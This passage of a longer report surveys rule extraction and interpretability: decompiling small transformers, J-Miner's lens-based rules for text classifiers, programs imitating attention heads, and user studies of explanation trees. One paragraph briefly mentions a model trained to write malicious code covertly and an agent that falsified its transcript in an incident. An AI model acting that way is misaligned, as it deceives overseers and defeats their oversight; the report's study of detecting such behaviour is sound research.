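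They also tried 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Transformers generalised on 14 of these, and decompilation succeeded for nine of those. It failed for all three languages on which the transformers did not generalise.

Transformers trained on the same task could turn out very differently:

| Task | Transformer | Accuracy, up to 50 symbols | Accuracy, 101–150 symbols | Decompiled |
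|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2 layers, 1 head | 100% | 99.1% | yes |
| Copying | 4 layers, 4 heads | 100% | 0% | no |
| Copying in reverse | 2 layers, 1 head | 100% | 99.2% | yes |
| Copying in reverse | 2 layers, 4 heads | 100% | 0% | no |

An ordinary test on inputs of the training length would not have distinguished the transformers in either pair. Size was not the obstacle, because the largest transformer that found the most frequent letter had as many layers and heads as the copying transformer that failed.

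The link between generalising and being decompilable partly results from how Huang and colleagues measured success. A program had to match the transformer on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including long ones on which a poor transformer's answers might follow no pattern. They therefore took six transformers that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and tried to match them on short inputs only. They succeeded with three but not with the other three, whose inner workings therefore seem to be complicated even where their answers are right.

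Whether a transformer generalised did not always predict whether it could be decompiled. When Huang and colleagues retrained transformers from different starting points, they could decompile two of the ten trained on one task, although none of the ten had generalised. On another task, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. Among the bracket languages, decompilation worked for nesting up to two, four and twelve levels but failed for three, although that transformer made no errors. It may well have learned much the same method as the others, because decompilation failed on the assumption about layer normalisation. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program for this reason.

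Whether a task is simple also depends on the type of network. An automaton needs only two states to tell whether a string has an even number of 1s, but the best transformer for this task got 63.2% right on the longest strings, compared with about 50% for guessing. Recurrent networks, however, learned a closely related Tomita grammar, which requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s, and Weiss and colleagues extracted it from them without difficulty.

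### When extraction fails

Extraction, then, mostly succeeded on models that had learned a simple algorithm and failed on those that had not. This is a problem for accountability because models without a simple algorithm are more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs, so people will more often need explanations of the models on which extraction tends to fail.

A developer could still treat a failed extraction as a warning before releasing a system. This would have flagged the four-layer copying transformer, which had a perfect score on short strings. Testing it on longer strings would have been easier, but only for someone who already suspected that length was the problem. The warning would sometimes be false, as with the three-level brackets, and it would not identify what was wrong. The method for recurrent networks is more helpful because it can find specific errors, such as "25.net", even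 when it runs out of time.

The results also bear on d'Avila Garcez's proposal to start extracting rules before training is finished. Huang and colleagues saved versions of two copying transformers during training and could not decompile most of the early ones. They could not decompile one version even though it already copied 99.9% of short strings and 81% of the longest correctly.

The second of these transformers copied strings in which single symbols may repeat but pairs may not. A version saved late in training made separate comparisons for the current symbol and the one before it. The final version combined three symbols at a time in a more complicated operation. Accuracy barely changed between the two versions, so a developer watching only the scores would not have known that the program extracted from the earlier one was out of date.

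These transformers were small, with at most four layers, and followed the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Each learned a single synthetic task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple program could express a whole language model, because its training data cover so much, including grammar and knowledge of the world. They think such a model could plausibly contain short programs for particular tasks, but have not tested this.

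## Extracting rules from pretrained language models

Huang and colleagues left open whether a language model contains short programs for particular tasks. Two 2026 studies looked for something similar in pretrained models, which learn from a very large body of text before anyone adapts them to a task. One extracts rules for a single decision, such as whether a message is spam, and the other writes programs for single attention heads.

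### The Jacobian lens

Rules need conditions that people can read. Language models make these easier to obtain because their last step already turns a vector into a score for every token in a vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which applies this step to vectors from earlier layers.

The earlier vectors are in a different format from the final one, so the lens has to convert them. It uses a Jacobian, a table of how much a small change to each number in one vector changes each number in another. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over a thousand texts, measuring the effect of a vector on the final vectors at its own position and all later ones:

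J = average of ∂(final vector) / ∂(vector at this layer)

word scores = U × norm(J × vector at this layer)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and U is the table it uses to turn final vectors into scores. Suppose that raising one number in the vector by 0.1 raises the score for "bad" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. These effects are 3 and 1 per unit, which average to 2, so a value of 1.5 adds 3 to the score for "bad" before rescaling. The averaging is meant to pick out words that the model is generally primed to produce and filter out effects peculiar to one text.

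The researchers tested the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by asking it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly in the lens just before the model gave it as the answer. When they swapped the soccer component of the vectors for a rugby component, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials, so the components that the lens reads affect the model's answers.

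However, they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's vectors, and the model could still write fluently when the researchers suppressed them. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, discuss an experiment in which Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French, but it went on writing in Spanish. A lens reading can therefore be right about what a model would report and still miss what drives its routine behaviour. Classifying thousands of messages a day might depend on what the model can report or on the routine processing that a lens can miss.

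### How J-Miner builds a rule

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the lens to extract rules from text classifiers. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 0.8 billion weights, on one task at a time. Six of the tasks had two possible answers. The resulting models classified 85.5% to 98% of test texts correctly, but their outputs included no reasons.

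J-Miner extracts a rule in four steps:

1. Apply the lens at every token of a text, in each of the last ten layers, and keep the three highest-scoring words each time.
2. Count a word as "on" for the text if it came up anywhere. Discard the names of the classes, such as "toxic", along with words from the prompt and words that are on for fewer than 3% of texts.
3. Rank the remaining words by how differently they behave in the two classes.
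4. Take the top words, usually 16, and fit a rule that predicts the classifier's decision from which of them are on.

The ranking uses the gap between two shares. If "hate" were on for 70% of the comments that the classifier labels toxic and 10% of the others, its gap would be 0.6. A rule with that single condition would match the classifier on 70% of the toxic comments and 90% of the others, an average of 80% across the two classes. This average always equals ½ + gap/2.

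The rule can take two forms. One is a Boolean rule, which joins up to five literals with AND and OR. The other is a scorecard, which gives each word a positive or negative weight:

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆

Each c is 1 if its word is on and 0 if it is off, and b is the score when every word is off. The answer is yes if the score is above zero.

One of the test tweets was "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The lens found "bad" and "worse", which have negative weights in the scorecard for sentiment, and "amazing", which has a positive one. The negative words outweighed the positive one, and the total was −2.255, so the scorecard called the tweet negative. The Boolean rule requires, among other things,

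NOT bad AND NOT worse

before it will call a tweet positive, so it gave the same answer. The classifier had also called the tweet negative.

### Fidelity on six tasks

Gao and colleagues compared these rules with scorecards built in the same way from words that appear in the text. The last two columns show the classifier's mistakes and how many of them the 16-variable scorecard repeated.

| Task | Fidelity, 1 variable | Fidelity, 16 variables | Fidelity, 16 words from the text | Classifier's mistakes | Repeated by the scorecard |
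|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 95.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 6 of 300 | 3 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% | 57 of 600 | 39 |
| Formal or informal | 83.3% | 95.3% | 78.7% | 31 of 600 | 24 |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 89.5% | 69.8% | 33 of 600 | 21 |
| Toxic comments | 77.8% | 90.5% | 61.0% | 87 of 600 | 62 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 58.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% | 67 of 600 | 37 |
| Average or total | 76.7% | 88.8% | 71.7% | 281 of 3,300 | 186 |

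Even a single variable does better on average than 16 words from the text. Spam is the exception, because ordinary word-matching already reaches 92.3% and looking inside the network gains only six percentage points. For toxic comments the gain is almost 30 points, presumably because people can be toxic without using any of a short list of words.

The Boolean rules are easier to read than the scorecards but somewhat less faithful, with an average fidelity of 86%. Increasing the number of variables to 64 raises fidelity on sarcasm to 82.8%, but few people would want to read a 64-line scorecard.

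### The 281 mistakes

People are most likely to contest a wrong decision. On the 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the rules agreed with the classifier only 66.2% of the time. The table implies 90% agreement on the texts that the classifiers got right. The average fidelity of 88.8% hides this difference because most decisions are right.

As with Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules, a rule that disagrees with a mistaken classifier must be right. Suppose a website removes a harmless comment because its classifier labels it toxic, and the commenter asks why. If the rule disagrees with the classifier, the website can tell her that the comment should have stayed up, but not why it was removed.

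Tossing a coin would repeat half of the mistakes, and the word-matching scorecards did hardly better, at 50.9%. The rules therefore capture something about the classifiers' errors, though not very much. To find out what they capture, Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the correct answers instead of the classifiers'. The refitted scorecards still repeated 63.7% of the mistakes, so most of the repeated mistakes must come from the variables themselves. For example, if the "hate" variable is on for a harmless comment, almost any sensible scorecard will tend to label the comment toxic.

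Even when the rules fail as explanations, they could help identify decisions that need human review. The rules and the classifiers disagreed on 397 of the 3,300 texts. The classifiers were wrong about 95 of those, or 24%, compared with only 6% of the texts where the two agreed. A company that sent every disagreement to a human moderator would have to review 12% of the decisions and would catch about a third of the mistakes. It would miss the other two-thirds, each of which would come with a rule that supports the wrong answer.

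### Why "amazing" need not mean amazing

The tweet about *Twilight* does not contain the word "amazing" and is plainly negative. The lens found "amazing" at "soooo". Qwen processes text from left to right, so it had not yet reached "bad". The lens is designed to find words that a model might go on to use, and "amazing" is likely after "soooo". The variable may therefore mean something closer to "a strong opinion is coming".

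On average, the word that names a variable appears in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the variable is on, and for toxic comments the figure is 1.5%. When Gao and colleagues ignored the cases where the word appears and refitted the scorecards to the rest, fidelity was almost unchanged, at 88.6%. Some of the information is at full stops, commas and other tokens without letters or digits. When they ignored readings at these tokens, fidelity for toxic comments fell from 90.5% to 84.7%.

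A literal such as "NOT bad" is just as easy to misread. It means only that "bad" never reached the top three in any layer at any token, not that the text is favourable.

The variables' names have little effect on fidelity. Gao and colleagues also tried an older tool, the logit lens, which skips the Jacobian and applies the model's last step directly to the earlier vectors. Across four tasks, 24 of the 64 variables it selected were complete English words, compared with 63 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens's other variables were fragments, such as "erci" and "pekt", or tokens in other scripts, including Arabic and Chinese. Average fidelity was 90.8% with the logit lens and 89.9% with the Jacobian lens. Scorecards full of fragments imitated the classifier at least as well as readable ones, so high fidelity is not evidence that the readable names are right.

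In an external commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports reproducing the main findings about the Jacobian lens on a larger Qwen model. He calls it highly unlikely that a model's concepts match its vocabulary one to one. Twenty-two, for example, may be a single concept in a model that has a separate token for each digit. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to produce many false positives, partly because people will misinterpret the words it outputs.

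### What happens when someone deletes the words

If the rules pick out what matters to the classifier, removing the relevant words should change its answer predictably. Gao and colleagues tested this by finding the variable that contributed most to each scorecard's total, then deleting the words where the lens had detected it. They predicted that the classifier's own score would fall if the variable's weight was positive and rise if it was negative. For comparison, they deleted the same number of words at random.

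In one comment, the lens detected "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words lowered the classifier's score from +7.00 to −6.13, where any score above zero means toxic. When "won" and "best" were deleted instead, the comment was still classified as toxic. The commenter could find this useful because she wrote the two words and could defend them.

Most cases were less clear. On average, the score moved in the predicted direction in 61% of cases, compared with 48% for random deletions. The difference held on all six tasks and was largest for toxic comments (59% against 38%). But more than a third of the test texts were excluded, for example because no variable was on or because the deletion would have removed half the words.

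The test also cannot isolate a single variable. Deleting "dark" and "shameless" switched off three other variables along with "hate". Gurnee and colleagues' swaps are better suited to isolating a variable because they change one component of a vector and leave the text unchanged, but Gao and colleagues did not try them on their classifiers.

### A better imitation with worse reasons

Gao and colleagues also made the rules usable without the original classifier. They trained a much smaller network, with 33 million weights, to predict from the text which of the 16 variables would be on, then applied the unchanged scorecard to its predictions. Average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. When they also trained this network to predict the classifier's decision, fidelity rose to 93.3%.

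The improvement is odd, because the small network predicted the variables poorly. The version with 93.3% fidelity got all 16 right for only 17.1% of texts, and got about four wrong on average. Its errors tended to push the score towards the classifier's answer. On the *Twilight* tweet, the version trained only on the variables missed "amazing" and switched on seven extra negative variables, which took the score from −2.255 to −8.782. The answer was still "negative", but the reasons listed for it were mostly different.

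Anyone who chose between these explanations by fidelity alone would choose the one whose reasons are less accurate. Gao and colleagues could see the problem because they had a record of the original classifier's internal variables, which an outsider with access only to its answers would not have.

### Programs that imitate attention heads

J-Miner describes a model's decisions but doesn't explain how the model's components work together. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) starts from the components. It uses a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, to write a short Python program for each attention head in four older or smaller models. Each program has to predict its head's attention weights from the text alone.

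For each attention head, Claude received examples of which tokens attended to which in simple children's stories. It wrote a program, then revised it once based on where the program had done well and badly. The library of 1,664 programs cost about $150. Huang and colleagues' method translates a transformer's weights step by step, whereas Claude's programs are guesses based on examples. These guesses are easy to test by running the programs and comparing their output with the heads' actual attention.

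Hayes and colleagues measured the overlap between the program's weights and the head's:

overlap = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the first, and the program puts all of its attention on the previous token. The smaller weights for each token add up to 0.8 and the larger weights to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The measure is fairly strict, since the program put 80% of the attention in the right place.

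The best program for each head had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. An appendix to the paper gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama on what appears to be the same measure, without explaining the difference. The fit was much worse for BERT, which reads text in both directions.

For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, another program in the library matched better than the one Claude had written for that head. The average overlap between a head and its own program was only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. Claude was evidently not very good at explaining a particular head, but it wrote enough programs that most heads had a reasonable match. Many of the matching programs are very simple. A large share of GPT-2's heads fit programs that attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it is.

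### Replacing heads with programs

A more demanding test is to put the programs into the model. Hayes and colleagues replaced the attention weights of the best-matched heads with those from the programs and measured the change in perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the correct next token)

Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% in the best case. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. A 16% rise would take that to 11.6. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well as before with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced, but each set had only 200 questions, so a drop of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

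Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of those heads, but their comparison with deletion makes this hard to accept. In TinyLlama, deleting the same heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did, until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On the multiple-choice questions, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results until about a third of TinyLlama's heads and half of GPT-2's were affected. If a model does as well without a head, its performance with a program in the head's place is weak evidence that the program captures what the head does.

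Replacing heads with programs works better than deleting them when more heads are involved, and on perplexity it works better in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level tested. The programs also have to be roughly right. When Hayes and colleagues gave heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. So some of the programs capture something the model depends on, but the share is probably well below 30% to 40%.

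Even a perfect program would explain only part of what an attention head does. It would predict which words the head attends to, but the original network would still compute what the head passes on. In "Lily lost her hat because she ran", a program might correctly predict that a head attends from "she" back to "Lily". The head could be passing on the name, the fact that Lily is a girl or the fact that she is one person, and the program would be the same in each case. The programs also don't cover the small networks that process each position after the heads. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer would require an account of all these parts and how they combine.

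### Features and circuits

Many researchers who study the inside of language models do not look for rules at all. They use sparse autoencoders to break a model's vectors down into features, which are patterns that ideally correspond to one concept each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild each vector from a few features out of a large collection:

vector ≈ a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + …

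Almost all the a's are zero for any given vector. In one comparison, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features, of which 32 could be active at a time, and used the features in place of words from the lens. Scorecards with 16 features averaged 91.7% fidelity on four tasks, slightly above the 89.9% for the lens. The classifiers were small and made only yes-or-no decisions, so this result does not show how much of a general-purpose model's behaviour such features could account for.

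Features have numbers instead of names, so someone has to look at the texts that activate feature 9,214, for example, and decide what they have in common, much as Townsend and colleagues did with their image filters. The lens avoids this work, but it produces names such as "amazing" that readers will take too literally.

An attribution graph goes further by showing which features influenced which others on the way to one answer. Researchers call this chain of influences a circuit. The graph is a local explanation, whereas a rule covers every text the classifier might receive. Graphs can also show that a model's explanation of its own answer is false. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work by the Anthropic group on how a language model adds numbers. The method given in the model's explanation had little to do with how it had reached the result.

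Readings of this kind might be more useful than rules to investigators of an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model deliberately trained to write malicious code, and found "secretly" and "trick" among its internal words. An agent that falsified its transcript would not change these readings by doing so. But investigators would need access to the model itself, which OpenAI had encrypted, and even with a list of suspicious words, they would still have to work out what the model was doing.

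### Extracting rules during training

In December 2025, d'Avila Garcez thought that the size of large language models might make extraction impossible. J-Miner does not refute this, because it explains only one narrow decision, but it suggests that size is less of an obstacle when the question is narrow. On the four tasks for which Gao and colleagues also tried larger Qwen models, average fidelity fell only from 89.9% to 87.7% as the model grew from 0.8 billion to 4 billion weights. The leading commercial models are far larger, and nobody has reported such a test on them.

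He proposes instead running the neurosymbolic cycle on small parts of a network while they are still learning, which would let experts ask questions about the extracted rules. If a rule is "A implies B", where A and B are patterns of activity, experts could ask for the smallest change to A that would make B unlikely, or whether B ever occurs without A.

He also expects rules to control the build-up of errors. A language model's small errors can accumulate over a long calculation, whereas the rules "A implies B", "B implies C" and "C implies D" lead from A to D with no loss of precision. This is true of reasoning with the rules, but when the chain is used to explain the network, each rule's mismatches with the network accumulate. If each rule matches the network in 95% of cases and the mismatches are independent, all three match in only about 86%. Townsend and colleagues ran into this problem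 when they linked rules across layers.

d'Avila Garcez does not report trying the proposal on a language model. His nearest example is the chest X-ray work, in which Ngan and colleagues extracted rules from a network that had finished training. The trouble that Huang and colleagues had with partly trained transformers is a reason for caution.

Fine-tuning may be the easiest place to start. Gao and colleagues trained most of their classifiers in four passes over 1,800 examples and extracted rules only after training ended. A developer could run J-Miner after each pass to check, for example, whether "hate" had begun to come up at words that are gloomy but not hateful. If so, she could add harmless comments containing those words to the training data before the next pass. Only the developer can do this, so people outside the company would depend on her to keep the intermediate rules and show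 them what she had changed.

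## Whether people understand extracted rules and use them well

A developer who extracts rules after each training pass still has to read them and draw the right conclusions. Most research on rule extraction, including that of Kopanja and colleagues, measures the length of the rules instead of testing whether people can do this. A few researchers have given people trees, rules or simple formulas and recorded what they did. The participants could usually read a short explanation, but it did not reliably help them make better decisions.

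### How an ontology changes a tree

In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (2021), Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues modified TREPAN, the method that grows a tree by querying a network, to make its trees favour more familiar concepts. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, uses an ontology, a formal hierarchy of the concepts in a subject. In an ontology for loans, "female" might come under "gender", which comes under "quality" and finally "entity".

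When TREPAN compares possible questions, it prefers the one with the highest information gain. Trepan Reloaded reduces this gain, and reduces it most for specific concepts:

adjusted gain = information gain × log(concepts under the feature) / log(concepts in the ontology)

A feature's count includes the feature itself and an empty concept at the bottom of the hierarchy. In a small example with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has a count of 2 and keeps 27% of its gain. "Gender" has a count of 4, because "male" and "female" are also under it, and keeps 54%. A question about a concept with a count of 2 is therefore preferred to one about gender only if it is more than twice as informative.

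A feature missing from the ontology keeps none of its information gain, so the tree can never include it. The ontology behind a small example loan tree from Confalonieri and colleagues had no concepts for credit history or education, so the tree includes neither. Gender comes first, ahead of being married or self-employed, because it is more abstract in the ontology.

This could badly mislead a rejected applicant. If the network refused her because of her credit history, the tree would have to show a different reason. She might also suspect sex discrimination because gender is at the top of the tree, although it is there partly because of the ontology.

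### What 63 people did with the trees

Confalonieri and colleagues trained one small network to predict loan decisions and another to predict heart disease. They extracted six decision trees from each network, one with an ontology and one without at each of three sizes, and no tree had more than 30 questions. The 63 participants in their study were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers; 28 had a doctorate and 47 already knew something about decision trees. Each participant worked with the trees for either loans or heart disease and did not know which trees had been extracted with the ontology.

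In the classification task, participants used a tree to decide a case described in a table. In the inspection task, they judged statements about, for example, whether a woman's level of education could affect the decision. In the action task, they read that someone had been turned down under the tree's rules and said what, if anything, that person could do to change the result. Participants also rated how easy the trees were to understand, from 1 to 5.

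| Task | Measure | TREPAN | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Average time | 43 seconds | 24 seconds |
| | Ease of understanding | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Average time | 28 seconds | 21 seconds |
| | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Action | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| | Average time | 117 seconds | 58 seconds |

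All these differences were statistically significant. A few very slow answers may have exaggerated the differences in average time, since the standard deviation for classification with TREPAN was 65 seconds. But participants were still faster with Trepan Reloaded when Confalonieri and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the times, which gives extreme values less influence. With both methods, participants answered more slowly and less accurately when the trees were more complex.

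The action task comes closest to what Eva, the rejected phone customer, would want to know. Even with the better trees, participants got a third of the answers wrong, and they were probably much better educated than most people who are refused a phone contract. A more detailed analysis found a clear improvement in accuracy on this task only for loans.

The scores measure how well people read the tree, because the correct answer was whatever the tree implied. What people would learn about the network also depends on the tree's fidelity. The ontology reduced fidelity only slightly, from 92.8% to 92.6% for loans and from 89.2% to 88.2% for heart disease. If people's reading errors are unrelated to the tree's errors, someone classifying loan cases would name the network's decision about 82% of the time with a TREPAN tree and 88% with a Trepan Reloaded tree. By the formula used above for TREPAN's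 original tests, the trees also repeated at least 80% of the network's mistakes.

On average, then, the small loss of fidelity was worth it, but the average does not reflect the problem of missing features. Suppose the network uses education but the tree leaves it out. A participant who says education cannot affect the decision would get full marks for reading the tree correctly, but she would be wrong about the network.

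### Rule length and plausibility

Researchers usually assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand, and some evidence supports this. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) found that people using larger models answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence. The pattern was weaker in parts of the study, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018).

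Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility. A rule is comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, and plausible if they are likely to accept it as an explanation. They illustrate this with rules learned from mushroom records. One rule, that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul, correctly identifies 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. Another has five conditions, concerning the veil, gills, ring, stalk surface and whether the mushroom bruises, and identifies 2,192. The first is easier to apply, but Fürnkranz and colleagues think the second looks more convincing.

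In a series of experiments testing this idea, 390 paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada made nearly 3,000 judgments. To study length, the experiments had workers compare a short rule with a long one that covered a similar number of cases and say which was more plausible. The rules concerned traffic deaths, quality of life in cities, film ratings and mushrooms. The workers showed no general preference for shorter rules, and they weakly preferred longer ones in two of the four subjects.

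Fürnkranz and colleagues chose topics in which people could understand a rule but not reliably tell whether it was true. Their results show what persuades people who have to rely on common sense, as a rejected applicant often does. A company could make its explanation more convincing by adding conditions that had no influence on the network's decision. Experts may also be persuaded this way. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite earlier work in which medical experts found rules more plausible when researchers added "supporting factors", which differ between patient groups but are not part of the learned rule.

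Keeping only the rules that sound plausible could also remove the most useful ones. A developer who did this might have deleted the asthma rule.

### Following bad advice about insulin

A person can understand why a system gave some advice and still be unable to tell whether the advice is good. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested both abilities with a system that advised people with type 1 diabetes on their insulin dose. The participants were healthy Dutch adults who imagined having the disease. Some received if-then explanations, for example that the temperature was below 10 degrees and that a different dose would have been right if it were above 30. Others received examples of similar past situations, and the rest received no explanation.

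The first experiment had 45 participants. After 18 practice cases, they had to predict the system's advice in 30 new cases and name the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were much better at naming the factor, and the type of explanation accounted for about 41% of the variation in those scores. But they were not significantly better at predicting the advice, perhaps because much of it was easy to guess without an explanation. They also felt more strongly that they understood the system than people without explanations did, but this feeling was unrelated to their scores.

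Kopanja and colleagues cite a study with better results, in which explanations from ANCHORS, the rule-building tool mentioned earlier, helped users predict a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort.

A second group of 45 people used a version of the insulin system that was wrong in a third of cases. During practice, they learned after each decision whether it was correct. Some errors came from slightly wrong thresholds. For example, people needed a lower dose if they planned more than 17 minutes of exercise, but the system used a threshold of 20. Someone who had worked out the correct threshold could have recognised the mistake from a rule that mentioned 20 minutes.

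Participants who saw rules or examples as explanations followed the system's advice more often than those who saw no explanation, but they made no more correct decisions. The evidence for this increase was weaker for rules than for examples. With rules, it was only just significant (p = 0.049) and depended on excluding one participant who had followed the advice only a third of the time. Inaccurate explanations cannot explain these results, because the system itself used a short list of rules and the explanations matched those rules.

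### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the most thorough evidence against relying on readable models. Its four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, tested whether seeing how a model works helps people follow it when it is right and correct it when it is wrong. The model was a linear formula that predicted New York apartment prices.

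In the first experiment, some participants saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each set could see the model's formula and half saw only its predictions, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so only the presentation could cause differences between the four groups. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

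People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it. However, on ordinary apartments their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the predictions.

The last apartments in the test were unusual, including one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for that apartment was far too high. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who could not, even though seeing the formula might have helped them notice the error. The reported statistics imply a small difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with prices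 closer to the US average, the difference was about 0.34.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. Having to guess the model's prediction first may also have fixed a high price in their minds. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved and no longer differed significantly between those who saw the formula and those who did not. Without the warning, participants still did worse if they saw the formula.

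Rules may not distract people in the same way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only a linear formula, and they say that decision trees or rule lists might produce different results. A single rule about one applicant also contains much less information than a formula with eight features. But the researchers' remedies would be easy to try with extracted rules. A doctor could record her own opinion before seeing the system's rule, and the system could warn her when a patient has an unusual combination of findings.

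### Developers, officials and people affected by decisions

The experimenters in New York used the formula well themselves. They saw from it that bathrooms were overvalued, so they looked for an apartment with too many and then invented a more extreme one. A developer looking for faults does much the same, since she can study the rules at length and choose which cases to test. The participants had to judge whatever apartment came next, so their poor results are weak evidence that readable rules would not help a developer.

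Confalonieri and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people with backgrounds in machine learning and programming answered questions about decision trees and rule lists. They did at least as well with the trees as with the lists, although the trees were much larger. Some had trouble with the structure of the lists, in which a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did. NeSyFOLD's rules for images have the same structure. But answering questions about a rule list is only part of finding a fault in the network.

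An official checking compliance might ask whether a lender's system takes sex into account. The inspection task is similar, and participants using Trepan Reloaded answered 90% of its questions correctly. An official would presumably have more time and practice than the participants had. However, missing features are a particular danger for her, because she may conclude that the network does not use a feature if it is absent from the tree. It would be safer to test the network on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

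The experiments provide the least evidence about people contesting a decision. None of the participants in the loan study had been refused a loan by the network, and van der Waa and colleagues recruited people without diabetes because patients' experience with insulin might have affected the results. A patient could use that experience to challenge bad advice. Someone refused a phone contract also knows things that the participants did not, such as whether an unpaid bill was hers. She may be better at noticing false information about herself, and more motivated to look for it. But that knowledge would not help her notice that a tree had left out the real reason for her refusal.
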